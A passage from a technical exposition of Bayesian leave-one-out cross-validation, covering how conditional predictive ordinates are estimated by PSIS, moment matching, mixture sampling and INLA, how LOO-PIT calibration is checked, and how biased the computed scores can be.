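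Vehtari and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating results from eight schools. They generated 100 data sets at each of 30 levels of variation between schools. A standard correction removed nearly all the bias, but the corrected score varied more than the scores from approximate leave-one-out methods, and the gain in accuracy was negligible for most purposes.

The elpd measures predictive performance, so the model with the higher elpd need not be the true one. Clayton and colleagues simulated two groups of exponentially distributed values and compared a model with one shared rate to a model with a separate rate for each group. When the shared-rate model was true, the probability that the product of CPOs selected it approached only 0.843 as the amount of data grew. With Gideon Schwarz's criterion, now known as BIC, that probability approaches 1.

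These differences mattered little for prediction. When the two groups had rates of 1 and 2, with 20 values each, two selection methods differed by 17 percentage points in how often they chose the correct model, but by only 1.5% in squared prediction error. When the rates were 1 and 1.5, with up to 12 values per group, always using the wrong model gave better predictions than always using the right one. The wrong model assumed that the groups shared one rate, but the analyst could estimate that rate from twice as many values.

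### Applications in ecology

Applied researchers often use CPOs to choose between models of the same measurements. Xu, Nandram and Manandhar (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of a Finite Population Mean Under Length-Biased Sampling*, studied the widths of 46 shrubs that crossed survey lines in a quarry. Wider shrubs are more likely to cross a line, so such a sample over-represents them. A model that allows for this had better CPOs than one that does not.

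A more recent use concerns the safe concentration of a pollutant. Regulators in many countries take the concentrations at which the pollutant seriously harms each of several tested species, fit a distribution to them and find its 5th percentile. They usually fit a normal distribution to the logarithms of the concentrations. In *Species Sensitivity Distribution revisited*, Alamichel, Arbel and colleagues (2026) compared this normal distribution with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every observation, and with a Bayesian mixture of normal distributions in which the data determine the number of components.

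They applied the three methods to data on nine contaminants. Three data sets had a little over 10 values, three had around 25 and three had more than 50. Within each size, one was roughly symmetric with a single peak, one was skewed and one had two peaks. They plotted the leave-one-out densities to see whether the flexible methods overfitted, since a method that fits individual points too closely predicts them badly when they are left out. They concluded that the mixture was at least as robust as the kernel estimate and adapted better to data with two peaks.

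The mixture's CPOs average over a posterior, while the normal and kernel methods each use a single fitted density. Averaging alone raised Model A's score by 2.88 nats in the five-value example. So in data sets of about ten species, some of the mixture's advantage over the normal distribution could come from averaging rather than from its flexible shape. A Bayesian fit of the normal model would separate the two effects.

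### Checking calibration with LOO-PIT

A leave-one-out score ranks models relative to each other, so a poor model can rank first if the others are worse. In Du's example with standard normal outcomes, the forecast with standard deviation 2 scores better than the one with 0.5, although it is twice as wide as it should be.

The leave-one-out probability integral transform (LOO-PIT) can detect such faults without a second model. It is the probability that the leave-one-out forecast gave to values up to and including the observed one:

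u_i = ∫_{−∞}^{y_i} p(ỹ | y_-i) dỹ.

If a continuous forecast with cumulative distribution F is correct, the chance that F(Y) is at most u is the chance that Y is at most F⁻¹(u), which is u. The values of F(Y) should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Analysts usually plot them as a histogram or, as in *LOO-PIT* (2024), a smoothed density. A hump in the middle means the forecasts are too wide. In Du's example, 82% of the values for the wide forecast would fall between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50% for a correct forecast. Peaks at both ends mean the forecasts are too narrow. If the forecast's standard deviation were 0.5, 41% of the values would fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10% for a correct forecast. If most values are near 1, the outcomes tend to be higher than the model predicts.

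A forecaster who gives the long-run distribution of temperatures every day can have perfectly even values while ignoring the season, so an even spread does not make a forecast informative. That forecaster would get a worse log score than one who used the season well, so the two measures complement each other.

LOO-PIT values are not independent, because each observation helps to predict all the others. In Model A, the signed distances of the five values from the mean of the other four are −2.5, −1.25, −1.25, 0 and 5. These distances add up to zero for any data, so any four of them determine the fifth.

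Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, prove that for correct models the correlation between two values shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The overall dependence is negligible when the effective number of parameters is small compared with n. Otherwise, the values spread more evenly than independent ones would, so standard tests of uniformity reject too rarely and miss faults in the model.

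Tesso and Vehtari's tests calculate a separate p-value for each LOO-PIT value and then combine them. The simplest to compute, PIET-C, measures how close each value is to 0 or 1:

p_i = 2 × min(u_i, 1 − u_i).

Another, POT-C, sorts the values and compares the i-th smallest with the distribution it would have in an independent uniform sample. A third, PRIT-C, is meant for discrete values. All three combine the p-values as

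T = (1/n) Σ tan[(0.5 − p_i)π].

Each term follows a Cauchy distribution if the model is correct. This distribution has such heavy tails that correlation between the terms barely affects the probability of a very large T. Comparing T with the same Cauchy distribution therefore gives a valid overall p-value when that p-value is small.

Tesso and Vehtari checked this on 5,000 simulated data sets in each of six settings, fitting a model that described the data well and testing it at the 5% level. PIET-C rejected the model in 4.7% to 5.2% of cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test that assumes independence, rejected it in at most 0.2%. POT-C rejected it in only 0.4% to 0.6% when the model was most complex relative to the amount of data, and in up to 6.8% otherwise.

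When the true distribution had heavier tails than the model, PIET-C detected the mismatch much more often than competing methods. The power of the new tests dropped to zero when the data had lighter tails than the model, so a forecast with tails that are too heavy can still pass them. Tesso and Vehtari recommend POT-C as the default and PIET-C for checking the tails.

In the five-value example, Model A's LOO-PIT values are 0.013, 0.13, 0.13, 0.5 and 0.999996, and Model B's are 0.16, 0.5, 0.5, 0.84 and 0.9999997. Tesso and Vehtari found the combination slightly more powerful when it drops p-values above 0.5. This variant gives PIET-C p-values of about 0.00004 for Model A and 0.000003 for Model B. Both models fail the test because of the 5, and Model B has the smaller p-value even though its leave-one-out score is higher.

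## Estimating the ordinates from a single fitted model

Each CPO can be written as an average over the full-data posterior, so the draws from a single fit are enough to estimate all n CPOs.

### The harmonic-mean identity

If the observations are independent given the parameters, the likelihood of the whole data set is the likelihood of y_i times that of the other observations. Bayes' rule, with its constant written out, is then

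p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y_-i | θ) p(y_i | θ) / p(y).

Dividing both sides by p(y_i | θ) removes observation i from the numerator on the right:

p(θ | y) / p(y_i | θ) = p(θ) p(y_-i | θ) / p(y).

Integrating over θ turns that numerator into p(y_-i), the density that the model gives to the other observations before seeing any data. Since p(y) = p(y_i | y_-i) p(y_-i), the right-hand side becomes 1/p(y_i | y_-i), and so

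1/CPO_i = ∫ [1/p(y_i | θ)] p(θ | y) dθ.

The reciprocal of the CPO is therefore the full-data posterior mean of 1/p(y_i | θ). With a flat prior, p(y) and p(y_-i) contain the same arbitrary constant, which cancels. Replacing the integral by an average over S posterior draws gives the estimator that Gelfand and colleagues proposed in 1992:

CPO_i ≈ 1 / [(1/S) Σ 1/p(y_i | θ_s)].

This is the harmonic mean of the S likelihood values. It requires only the likelihood of each observation at each draw, which usually takes little computation compared with fitting the model.

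The first step of the derivation assumed that the observations are independent given the parameters, and Vehtari and colleagues state the same condition. Observations can still be related through a parameter, such as a school effect shared by pupils at the same school. The condition fails in a model where each error is correlated with the one before. The identity then holds with p(y_i | θ) replaced by p(y_i | y_-i, θ), which may take more work to compute.

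The running example has a closed form. Under Model A's full-data posterior, μ is normal with mean 1 and variance 0.2, so the distance δ = 5 − μ is normal with mean 4 and variance 0.2. For a normal δ with mean m and variance v, a standard integral gives

E[exp(rδ²/2)] = (1 − rv)^(−1/2) exp(rm² / [2(1 − rv)]) when rv < 1,

and an infinite value otherwise. The reciprocal likelihood of the value 5 is √(2π) exp(δ²/2), so r = 1 and its posterior mean is

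2.507 × 0.8^(−1/2) × exp(16/1.6) = 61,729.

The CPO is 1/61,729 = 0.0000162, and its logarithm is −11.03. The direct calculation from the other four values gave the same result.

An estimate from a finite number of draws can be far from this value. Suppose three draws of μ are 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5. The densities at 5 are then 0.000025, 0.000134 and 0.000873. Their harmonic mean is 0.000062, and its logarithm is −9.70, which is 1.3 nats too high. The draw at 0.6 contributes 82% of the sum of reciprocals, so the estimate depends mostly on that one draw.

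### Importance weights and leverage

The harmonic mean is a case of importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution to compute averages over another. Each posterior draw θ_s gets the weight w_s = 1/p(y_i | θ_s), which cancels the influence of y_i on the posterior. The weighted draws represent the leave-one-out posterior, so Σ w_s h(θ_s) / Σ w_s estimates the leave-one-out mean of any quantity h(θ). When h(θ) is p(y_i | θ), every term in the numerator is 1 and the formula reduces to the harmonic mean. Other choices of h give other leave-one-out quantities, including LOO-PIT values.

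The full-data posterior tends to be narrower than the leave-one-out posterior because it is conditioned on one more observation. Few of its draws therefore fall in the outer regions that the leave-one-out posterior covers, and those few receive very large weights.

In normal regression with known noise variance and a flat prior, the severity of the problem depends on an observation's leverage, h_i, which is how much its fitted value changes when the observation increases by one unit. In Model A the fitted value is the mean of five observations, so every leverage is 0.2. Leverage is also the posterior variance of the fitted value in units of the noise variance, so it replaces v in the integral above. The posterior density falls off like exp(−δ²/(2h_i)) while w^r grows like exp(rδ²/2), so the r-th moment of the weights, E[w^r], is finite only if h_i is below 1/r.

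The variance involves the second moment, so it is infinite once leverage reaches 1/2. Mario Peruggia studied this condition in 1997. *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators* (Epifani, MacEachern and Peruggia, 2008) extends it to moments of any order and to the removal of several observations at once. The paper also shows that if the first two moments are finite, the estimated CPO follows a central limit theorem and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√S.

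Comparing the two posteriors gives the same limit. Yao and Tikhonov (2026), in *Post-stratified importance sampling*, note that when both distributions are normal with the same centre, the weights have infinite variance if the target has at least twice the variance of the distribution the draws came from. In units of the noise variance, the fitted value has variance h_i under the full-data posterior and h_i/(1 − h_i) under the leave-one-out posterior. The second is twice the first exactly when h_i is 1/2. For Model A, the two variances are 0.2 and 0.25.

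Leverages in a regression add up to the number of coefficients, provided that none of the explanatory variables is redundant. Silva and Zanella (2022), in *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models*, point out that a model with at least half as many coefficients as observations must therefore have an observation with infinite-variance weights. An informative prior lowers the leverages, but they prove that the threshold of 1/2 still applies to the lowered values. They also show that as more independent explanatory variables are added while the number of observations stays fixed, every leverage approaches V/(V + σ²), where V is the prior variance of a fitted value and σ² is the noise variance. The weights eventually have infinite variance if V is larger than σ², as it is under most common priors.

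The estimate still converges to the CPO as the number of draws grows, even if its variance is infinite, but the convergence can be extremely slow. In a simulation by Silva and Zanella with 100 observations and 100 coefficients, ten times as many draws reduced the mean squared error by about 18%, compared with the usual 90%.

If the noise variance is unknown, outliers can cause the same failure at low leverage. Under the standard noninformative prior, Epifani and colleagues show that a finite variance also requires more than p + 2 observations, where p is the number of coefficients, and a positive value of

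RSS − 2e_i² / (1 − 2h_i),

where RSS is the residual sum of squares and e_i is the residual of observation i. If Model A had an unknown standard deviation, its RSS would be 22 and the residual of the 5 would be 4, giving 22 − 32/0.6 = −31.3. The weights for the 5 would have infinite variance despite a leverage of only 0.2. Replacing both 2s by r shows that the moments would be finite only up to order 1.08.

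Epifani and colleagues found both causes in one set of 11 reaction speeds, measured at different concentrations of a chemical and fitted with a curve that rises and then levels off. The observation at the highest concentration had a leverage just above 1/2 for some plausible curves, and its weights had finite moments only up to order 1.32. The two observations at the lowest concentration had speeds of 67 and 51. The faster one had a leverage below 1/2, but its residual was so large that its weights had finite moments only up to order 1.59.

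### A finite variance with a large error

Model A with known variance has finite-variance weights for all five values, but this does not guarantee an accurate estimate from 4,000 draws. For the value 5, the integral with r = 2 gives the second moment:

E[w²] = 2π × 0.6^(−1/2) × exp(16/0.6).

The square of the mean is 2π × 0.8^(−1) × exp(20). Dividing the first by the second gives

E[w²] / E[w]² = (0.8/√0.6) × exp(6.667) = 811.5.

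Subtracting 1 gives 810.5, the variance of a single weight divided by its squared mean. The average of 4,000 independent weights has a relative variance of 810.5/4,000 = 0.203 and a relative standard error of √0.203 = 0.45. A small relative change in a quantity changes its logarithm by about the same amount, so the standard error of the log CPO is about 0.45 nats.

| Value | Distance from the mean of all five | Relative variance of one weight | Standard error of the log CPO, 4,000 draws |
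|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 4 | 810.5 | 0.45 |

All five values have the same leverage, so the differences come entirely from each value's distance from the mean. Reducing the error for the value 5 to 0.05 nats would take about 324,000 draws. By the same first-order calculation, 4,000 draws from the leave-one-out posterior would leave an error of 0.083 nats.

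The leave-one-out posterior for the 5 is centred on 0, so values of μ below 0 carry half of the total weight. Only 1.3% of the full-data posterior lies there, or about 51 of 4,000 draws. Values of μ below about −0.57, more than 3.5 standard deviations below the full-data posterior mean, carry 13% of the total weight, but on average only about one of 4,000 draws would fall in that range.

The error is therefore skewed. Most runs contain too few extreme draws, so the average weight is too small and the estimated CPO is too high. Occasionally, a very extreme draw makes the estimated CPO much too low. Most runs have an error below 0.45 nats, because rare runs contribute most of the variance. For the same reason, an error estimate calculated from the spread of the weights in a single run will usually be too small.

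### Pareto smoothed importance sampling

One remedy is truncated importance sampling, which replaces any weight above √S times the average with that limit. For S = 4,000 draws, the limit is about 63 times the average weight. Truncation guarantees a finite variance, but shrinking the largest weights tends to make the estimated CPO too high.

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, introduced a gentler correction, PSIS. It replaces the largest weights by values from a smooth curve fitted to them. The curve is a generalized Pareto distribution, with density

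(1/σ) [1 + k(w − u)/σ]^(−1/k − 1) for w > u,

where u is the point at which the tail begins, σ sets its scale and k its heaviness. Most standard distributions have upper tails that approach this shape as u increases. For each observation, PSIS takes these steps:

1. Compute the S raw weights 1/p(y_i | θ_s) and sort them.
2. Treat the M largest as the tail, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S. With 4,000 draws, M is about 190.
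3. Fit the generalized Pareto distribution to those M weights. Shrink the estimate of k slightly towards 0.5, as if ten more tail weights had indicated that value.
4. Replace the z-th smallest of the M weights by the fitted distribution's quantile at (z − 1/2)/M, for z from 1 to M.
5. Cut any new weight that exceeds the largest raw weight down to that value.
6. Estimate the CPO as Σ w_s p(y_i | θ_s) / Σ w_s with the new weights, and report the fitted k, known as Pareto k-hat.

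A generalized Pareto distribution with positive k has finite moments only of orders below 1/k, so its variance is finite when k is below 1/2 and its mean when k is below 1. In normal regression with known variance and a flat prior, moments are finite up to order 1/h_i, where h_i is the leverage, so k in the far tail equals h_i. For the two troublesome reaction speeds, the limits on the order are 1.32 and 1.59, so k is about 0.76 and 0.63, respectively.

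Vehtari and colleagues found importance sampling very stable when k-hat was below 1/3. Between 0.5 and 0.7 the raw weights have infinite variance, but PSIS still converged at a practical rate. Above 0.7 convergence was too slow to be useful and the error estimates became unreliable, so the software warns the user. The usual advice is to refit the model without any such observation.

The mean of the weights is 1/CPO_i, which is finite, so the true tail cannot have a k above 1. The estimate k-hat can still exceed 1 because it describes only the part of the tail that the draws have reached. For the observation with value 5, the weights have a k of 0.2 in the far tail, but a Pareto distribution fitted to the largest 190 of 4,000 weights has a k of about 0.75. The estimate varies by about 0.13 from one run to another, so it would be above 0.7 in some runs and below it in others. A rule based on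 leverage alone would not flag this observation.

Post-stratified importance sampling, which Yao and Tikhonov proposed in November 2026, takes the smoothing further by fitting a density to all the weights. It uses a flexible mixture of normal distributions for the bulk and a generalized Pareto distribution for the tail, then integrates numerically over the fitted density. The general method also needs a regression of the quantity of interest on the weight, but this step is unnecessary for the CPO because p(y_i | θ) is the reciprocal of the weight. That leaves only the density of the weights to estimate, however many parameters the model has.

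Yao and Tikhonov tested the method on a normal example with k = 0.6, where it estimated the log CPO more accurately than PSIS did. The method also produces an uncertainty interval for the estimate. The theory assumes independent draws, so Yao and Tikhonov recommend keeping only a spaced-out subset when successive draws are strongly correlated.

### Moment matching

Smoothing changes the weights but leaves the draws where they are. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2019), in *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling*, instead move the draws towards the leave-one-out posterior, without any new sampling. As Vehtari and Bockting describe it, moment matching works on one observation at a time:

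1. Compute the PSIS weights and k-hat. Stop if k-hat is low enough.
2. Shift all the draws by the same amount, so that their plain mean equals the weighted mean of the original draws.
3. Recompute the weights and k-hat for the shifted draws.
4. If k-hat is still too high, rescale each parameter to match the weighted variances, and recompute.
5. If necessary, transform the draws again to match the weighted covariances.
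6. If k-hat remains above the threshold, refit the model without the observation.

If θ_s moves to θ′_s, its weight must be recomputed as p(θ′_s) p(y_-i | θ′_s) divided by p(θ_s) p(y | θ_s), up to a constant. The moved draws keep the shape of the original posterior, including any skewness or separate peaks, so the method does not need a formula for that shape.

For the value 5, the ideal shift moves the centre of the draws from 1 to 0, which reduces the first-order standard error with 4,000 draws from 0.45 to 0.19 nats. Also rescaling the variance from 0.2 to 0.25 turns the draws into exact draws from the leave-one-out posterior and reduces the standard error to 0.083 nats.

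Some error remains because the CPO averages p(5 | μ), which is largest at values of μ that are unlikely under the leave-one-out posterior. Paananen and colleagues therefore recommend adapting the draws twice, once for the numerator and once for the denominator of the weighted average, and combining the two sets. For a CPO, the best distribution for the numerator is the full-data posterior, which is proportional to p(θ | y_-i) p(y_i | θ), so the combined set should be half original draws and half matched ones.

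If the matching were perfect, the relative variance with S draws in total would be

(2/S) ∫ [p(θ | y) − p(θ | y_-i)]² / [p(θ | y) + p(θ | y_-i)] dθ.

The integral cannot exceed 2, so the standard error is at most 2/√S, or 0.032 nats with 4,000 draws, for any observation in any model. In practice, matching is imperfect because it estimates the target's mean and variance from the same unstable weights it is meant to repair. Vehtari and Bockting found it more useful as a check on PSIS than as an estimator.

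### Mixture importance sampling

Silva and Zanella replace the full-data posterior with a distribution that covers all the leave-one-out posteriors at once:

q(θ) ∝ p(θ | y) × [1/p(y_1 | θ) + … + 1/p(y_n | θ)].

Each term in the brackets removes one observation from the posterior, so q is a mixture of the n leave-one-out posteriors. Sampling from it takes one additional run of Markov chain Monte Carlo, at about the same cost as the original fit. For observation i, draw s then receives the weight

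v_is = [1/p(y_i | θ_s)] / [1/p(y_1 | θ_s) + … + 1/p(y_n | θ_s)],

and the estimate of CPO_i is Σ v_is p(y_i | θ_s) / Σ v_is, with both sums over the draws.

The weight v_is is the probability that draw s came from the i-th leave-one-out posterior, so it cannot exceed 1. Silva and Zanella prove that the estimator has finite variance whenever the CPOs are positive and the full-data predictive density is finite at each observation. For regressions in which the prior variance of the fitted values stays bounded, they also prove that the estimator's variance stays bounded as the number of coefficients grows.

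Each leave-one-out posterior's share of the mixture is proportional to 1/CPO_i, so more draws go to the observations that are hardest to predict. This can leave too few draws for the others. In the five-value example, 1/CPO is 61,729 for the value 5 and sums to about 47 for the other four values, so only about 3 of 4,000 draws would come from those four values' leave-one-out posteriors.

Vehtari and Bockting balance the mixture by multiplying each term 1/p(y_j | θ) by a preliminary PSIS estimate of CPO_j, which gives the leave-one-out posteriors about equal shares. A matching factor in the final formula keeps the estimates consistent. Even after balancing, a mixture of very different posteriors can have several separate peaks. A Markov chain may stay at one peak and miss the rest, so the chains need their own convergence checks. Vehtari and Bockting also supply an error estimate, which the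 original method lacked.

### Integrating out group parameters

Many models give each group, or even each observation, its own parameter. A model of exam results might include an effect for each school, drawn from a common distribution whose mean and spread are also unknown. Importance sampling often fails for such models, however large the data set. *Approximating Cross-validatory Predictive Evaluation in Bayesian Latent Variables Models* (2014) attributes this to the omitted observation's parameter. The full-data posterior confines that parameter to values that fit the observation well, while the leave-one-out posterior lets it vary much more widely.

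Suppose each of n observations is y_i = b_i + noise, where the noise is normal with variance 1, the b_i are normal with mean μ and known variance τ², and μ has a flat prior. The posterior variance of b_i is then (τ² + 1/n)/(1 + τ²). This is the leverage, which determines whether the weights 1/p(y_i | b_i) have finite variance. With τ² = 1 and 100 observations, the leverage is 0.505, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the weights have infinite variance. With a million observations, it would still be just above 0.5.

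The remedy is to average over b_i before computing the weights. With φ for the parameters that all groups share, the weight becomes 1/p(y_i | φ), where

p(y_i | φ) = ∫ p(y_i | b_i, φ) p(b_i | φ) db_i.

In the example, y_i given μ is normal with mean μ and variance 1 + τ². The leverage is then 1/n, or 0.01 with 100 observations. The CPO is the same as before, and only its computation changes.

When a group contains several observations and only one is left out, the others still carry information about the group's parameter. Vehtari and Bockting then use a ratio of two integrals for each draw of the shared parameters:

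p(y_i | other observations in the group, φ) = ∫ p(y_g | b_g, φ) p(b_g | φ) db_g / ∫ p(y_g without y_i | b_g, φ) p(b_g | φ) db_g.

Here y_g is all the observations in the group. Analysts can usually compute these integrals from the saved draws after the fit, so they can wait to do so until a diagnostic indicates a problem.

For normal data the integrals have exact formulas. For other data, the Laplace approximation is a common choice. It replaces the integrand with a normal curve centred on the integrand's peak, and can fail when the integrand is far from bell-shaped, as may happen with Student t data. Numerical quadrature, which evaluates the integrand at a set of chosen points, is practical when each group has one or two parameters. Any error in the integral causes an error in the CPO.

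### CPOs without random draws in INLA

Integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA) applies the same idea to the whole model and uses no random draws. It works for latent Gaussian models, a large class that includes many regressions with spatial, temporal or group effects. *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models* (Liu and Rue, 2024) defines these as models in which each observation depends on the unknown effects only through a single number, its linear predictor η_i, and the effects have a joint normal prior. A few other parameters φ, such as variances, control that prior and the noise.

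INLA approximates the posterior of the effects by a normal distribution at each of several values of φ, and then combines the results by numerical integration. The CPOs come from applying the harmonic-mean identity twice. At a fixed φ it gives a one-dimensional integral over the linear predictor,

1/p(y_i | y_-i, φ) = ∫ p(η_i | y, φ) / p(y_i | η_i, φ) dη_i,

and a second average, over the posterior of φ, gives the CPO:

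1/CPO_i = ∫ p(φ | y) / p(y_i | y_-i, φ) dφ.

Both integrals use quantities that INLA already computes during the fit. *Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (2017) refers readers to a 2010 chapter by Held, Schrödle and Rue for a review and practical guide.

This method has no Monte Carlo error, but an influential observation can still make the estimate inaccurate, because dividing by p(y_i | η_i, φ) magnifies the tail of an approximate posterior. For the value 5 in Model A, the linear predictor is μ, whose posterior is centred on 1. The integrand for the CPO peaks at 0, about 2.2 posterior standard deviations away, so numerical integration over three standard deviations either side of the posterior mean would miss 25% of the integral and put the log CPO 0.28 nats too high. In models with non-normal data, the normal approximation may also be inaccurate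 that far from the centre.

The R-INLA software reports a failure indicator between 0 and 1 for each observation. *Latent Gaussian modeling and INLA* (2017) explains that values far from 0 mean the calculation violated its internal assumptions. In that paper's space-time example, some observations had an indicator of 1. According to *Integrated Nested Laplace Approximations (INLA)* (2019), the function inla.cpo recomputes the flagged CPOs by refitting the model without each of those observations in turn.

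## How far the computed scores can be wrong

Taking logarithms biases the computed leave-one-out scores. Averaged over repeated runs, the score is too low if the model is refitted and too high if importance sampling is used.

### The direction and size of the bias

Refitting the model without observation i gives draws from the leave-one-out posterior, and the average of p(y_i | θ_s) over those draws is an unbiased estimate of the CPO. The logarithm of that estimate is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equal overestimate raises it. Suppose the CPO is 0.01 and two runs give 0.005 and 0.015. The estimates average 0.01, but their logarithms, −5.298 and −4.200, average −4.749, which is 0.144 nats below ln 0.01.

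Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of the logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Importance sampling averages the weights 1/p(y_i | θ_s) without bias, but the log CPO is minus the logarithm of that average. The minus sign reverses the inequality, so the estimate is too high on average.

To find the size of the bias, write the estimated CPO as the true one times 1 + e, where the relative error e averages zero over many runs. For small e,

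ln(1 + e) ≈ e − e²/2.

The first term averages zero and the second averages minus half the variance of e. To first order, the standard deviation of e is also the Monte Carlo standard error of the log CPO. The bias is therefore about half the squared standard error in size, negative for refitting and positive for importance sampling.

Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, work out the error of refitting for normal data with known variance, which covers Model A. The relative variance of p(y_i | μ) for a single draw is

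√(1 + c²/(1 + 2c)) × exp(cD² / [(1 + c)(1 + 2c)]) − 1,

where c is the variance of the leave-one-out posterior and D is the distance of the observation from its mean, both in units of the noise. For the value 5, c is 1/4 and D is 5, so the relative variance is 27.6. With 4,000 independent draws it falls to 0.0069, which gives a standard error of 0.083 nats and a bias of only −0.0035. Unsmoothed importance sampling had a standard error of 0.45 nats for the same value, so its bias is about +0.10.

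The error grows exponentially with the squared distance. If the outlier were 10 instead of 5, half of its CPO would come from values of μ above 2, which is four standard deviations from the centre of the leave-one-out posterior. Only about 12% of runs with 4,000 draws would contain any such value. The other 88% would miss half the integral, and their log scores would be at least 0.69 nats too low on average. The half-squared-error formula no longer applies, because it assumes small errors. In Gustafsson and Villani's simulations, it was accurate for outliers up to about three standard deviations away.

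Small biases can also accumulate, because they all have the same sign. Refitting uses separate draws for each observation, so the Monte Carlo errors are independent and their variances add (Cooper, Vehtari and colleagues, 2023, *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov chain Monte Carlo*). The total bias is therefore about half the square of the total standard error. A total standard error of 0.2 nats implies a bias of about 0.02 nats, and one of 3 nats implies a bias of about 4.5 nats.

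Cooper and colleagues considered Monte Carlo error a minor concern when comparing models, because it is typically ten times smaller than the sampling uncertainty. In their example with 50 groups, the comparison settled after a few hundred iterations per chain. They also warned that outliers far in the tails can cause numerical problems, and two studies from autumn 2026 examined how serious these can be.

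### The CV bridge

In November 2026, Vehtari and Bockting tested the main methods on 37 combinations of models and data. They ran most of the methods 100 times on each combination, with 4,000 draws. The combinations came from 24 models, 13 of which appeared a second time with their group parameters integrated out. Eighteen of the 37 left out a whole group at a time, such as all the measurements from one person. Vehtari and Bockting chose many of the combinations because they were hard, so the failure rates do not show how often the methods fail in ordinary use.

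Earlier tests had treated refitting as exact. To measure the error of refitting itself, Vehtari and Bockting needed something more accurate, and they developed the CV bridge. Refitting uses only draws from the leave-one-out posterior and importance sampling only draws from the full-data posterior. The CV bridge uses both. It finds the value λ that satisfies

λ = (average of p/(ap + bλ) over the leave-one-out draws) / (average of 1/(ap + bλ) over the full-data draws),

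where p is p(y_i | θ) at each draw, a is the share of full-data draws and b the share of leave-one-out draws. Since λ appears on both sides, the computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until λ stops changing. Setting a to 0 turns the formula into the refitting estimate, and setting b to 0 turns it into the harmonic mean.

When both shares are positive, no term in the first average can exceed 1/a and none in the second can exceed 1/(bλ), so a few extreme draws cannot dominate the result. For the value 5 in Model A, 4,000 draws from each posterior give a standard error of about 0.027 nats, while 8,000 leave-one-out draws would give 0.059.

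The full-data and leave-one-out posteriors have to overlap. If they are too far apart, the method first shifts the full-data draws to the mean of the leave-one-out draws, and it rejects the result if that does not help. Vehtari and Bockting needed a different reference for three of the 24 models.

There were two checks on the references. Using 16,000 draws from each posterior instead of 4,000 moved the average by at most 0.13 nats for 23 models and 0.31 for the other. The references also agreed with PSIS after integration to within 0.38 nats in nearly every case where the two could be compared, although the methods share no computation.

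### Where refitting fails

Refitting was badly wrong for five of the 24 models:

| Data and model | Parts left out, one at a time | Average error (nats) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach counts, Poisson regression | 262 observations | −17 | Tails too thin for the data |
| Another four-parameter Poisson regression | 262 observations | −78 | Tails too thin for the data |
| Questionnaire answers, ordered-logistic model | 316 people | −5 | Many small biases |
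| Pupil measurements, two normal models | 20 people | about −48 each | Very influential groups |

In the two Poisson regressions, a few observations lie so far out in the tails that almost none of the draws give them a realistic density. Taking more draws helps little. Under the half-squared-error formula, four times as many draws should shrink a bias of −78 nats to about −20, but the bias shrank only to −69. In the questionnaire model, no single person's score had a large error, but an average bias of 0.016 nats per person lowers the total for 316 people by 5 nats.

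The pupil models fail because each person has up to 120 measurements. A refit without one person contains no information about that person's own parameters, so the software draws them from the distribution for people in general. Hardly any of those draws fit all of that person's measurements. Integrating out the personal parameters eliminated the error in one of the two models but reduced it from −48 to −30 nats in the other.

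Refitting worked well for the remaining 19 models. For 18 of them, its bias was at most 0.36 nats and its typical error was below 1 nat. The typical error was 1.2 nats for the other model, a Poisson model of the roach counts with an extra parameter for each observation.

An analyst who runs the computation once cannot see these averages. Vehtari and Bockting therefore estimate the error from the draws of a single run, as

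√(standard error² + predicted bias²),

and trust the score only if the result is below 1 nat. For refitting, they fit a tail to the largest densities before computing the standard error, because the extreme draws that matter most are often missing from the sample. Model A would pass easily. By Gustafsson and Villani's formula, refitting all five values with 4,000 draws each has a predicted error of about 0.09 nats.

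The rule rejected every run of the five failed models. It detected large error better than it measured it, predicting a bias of −40 nats where the actual bias was −78. It also rejected nearly every run for two models whose typical errors were only 0.74 and 0.68 nats. Vehtari and Bockting acknowledge that the threshold of 1 nat is a choice. An analyst whose models differ by 20 nats can tolerate a larger error than one whose models differ by 2.

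### PSIS above the threshold

For PSIS, the trust rule also requires every k-hat to be at most 0.7. PSIS was accurate when this held. But on most of the 24 models, many observations had a k-hat above 0.7, and the scores were much too high. The worst leave-one-out case was the roach model with one parameter per observation, where the bias was 249 nats and the predicted bias was about 10.

Above the threshold, the predicted bias was usually between 4 and 17 times too small. For six models the predicted error was below 1 nat although the actual error was between 1.1 and 3.4, and only the k-hat check detected the problem. The prediction fails because it is computed from the same draws as the score, and those draws may never reach the region that matters.

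Even when PSIS scores are reliable, their standard error can be too small. All observations share one set of draws, so a draw that raises one log CPO tends to raise others too. The widely used R package loo ignores this correlation when it combines the errors. In seven cases where PSIS worked, 95% intervals calculated that way contained the error in 81% of runs, compared with 94% when Vehtari and Bockting allowed for the correlation.

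Integrating out the group parameters was the most effective correction. In models scored by leaving out groups, it reduced biases of 7 to 340 nats to at most 0.38, except in one pupil model, where 27 nats remained. But the diagnostics cannot detect error from an inaccurate integral, because every draw and every run shares it. With a plain Laplace approximation, the questionnaire model's score was 22 nats too low, yet every k-hat was below 0.44 and the rule classified every run as reliable. Analysts can check quadrature by adding points until the result stops changing.

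### The mixed record of moment matching

Vehtari's FAQ (last modified March 2026) says that refitting the model for a flagged observation is exact and that moment matching works better than PSIS in challenging cases. In an example with 262 observations, 13 of them above the threshold, ArviZ's *Moment matching for improved PSIS-LOO-CV* recommends moment matching as an efficient alternative to 13 refits.

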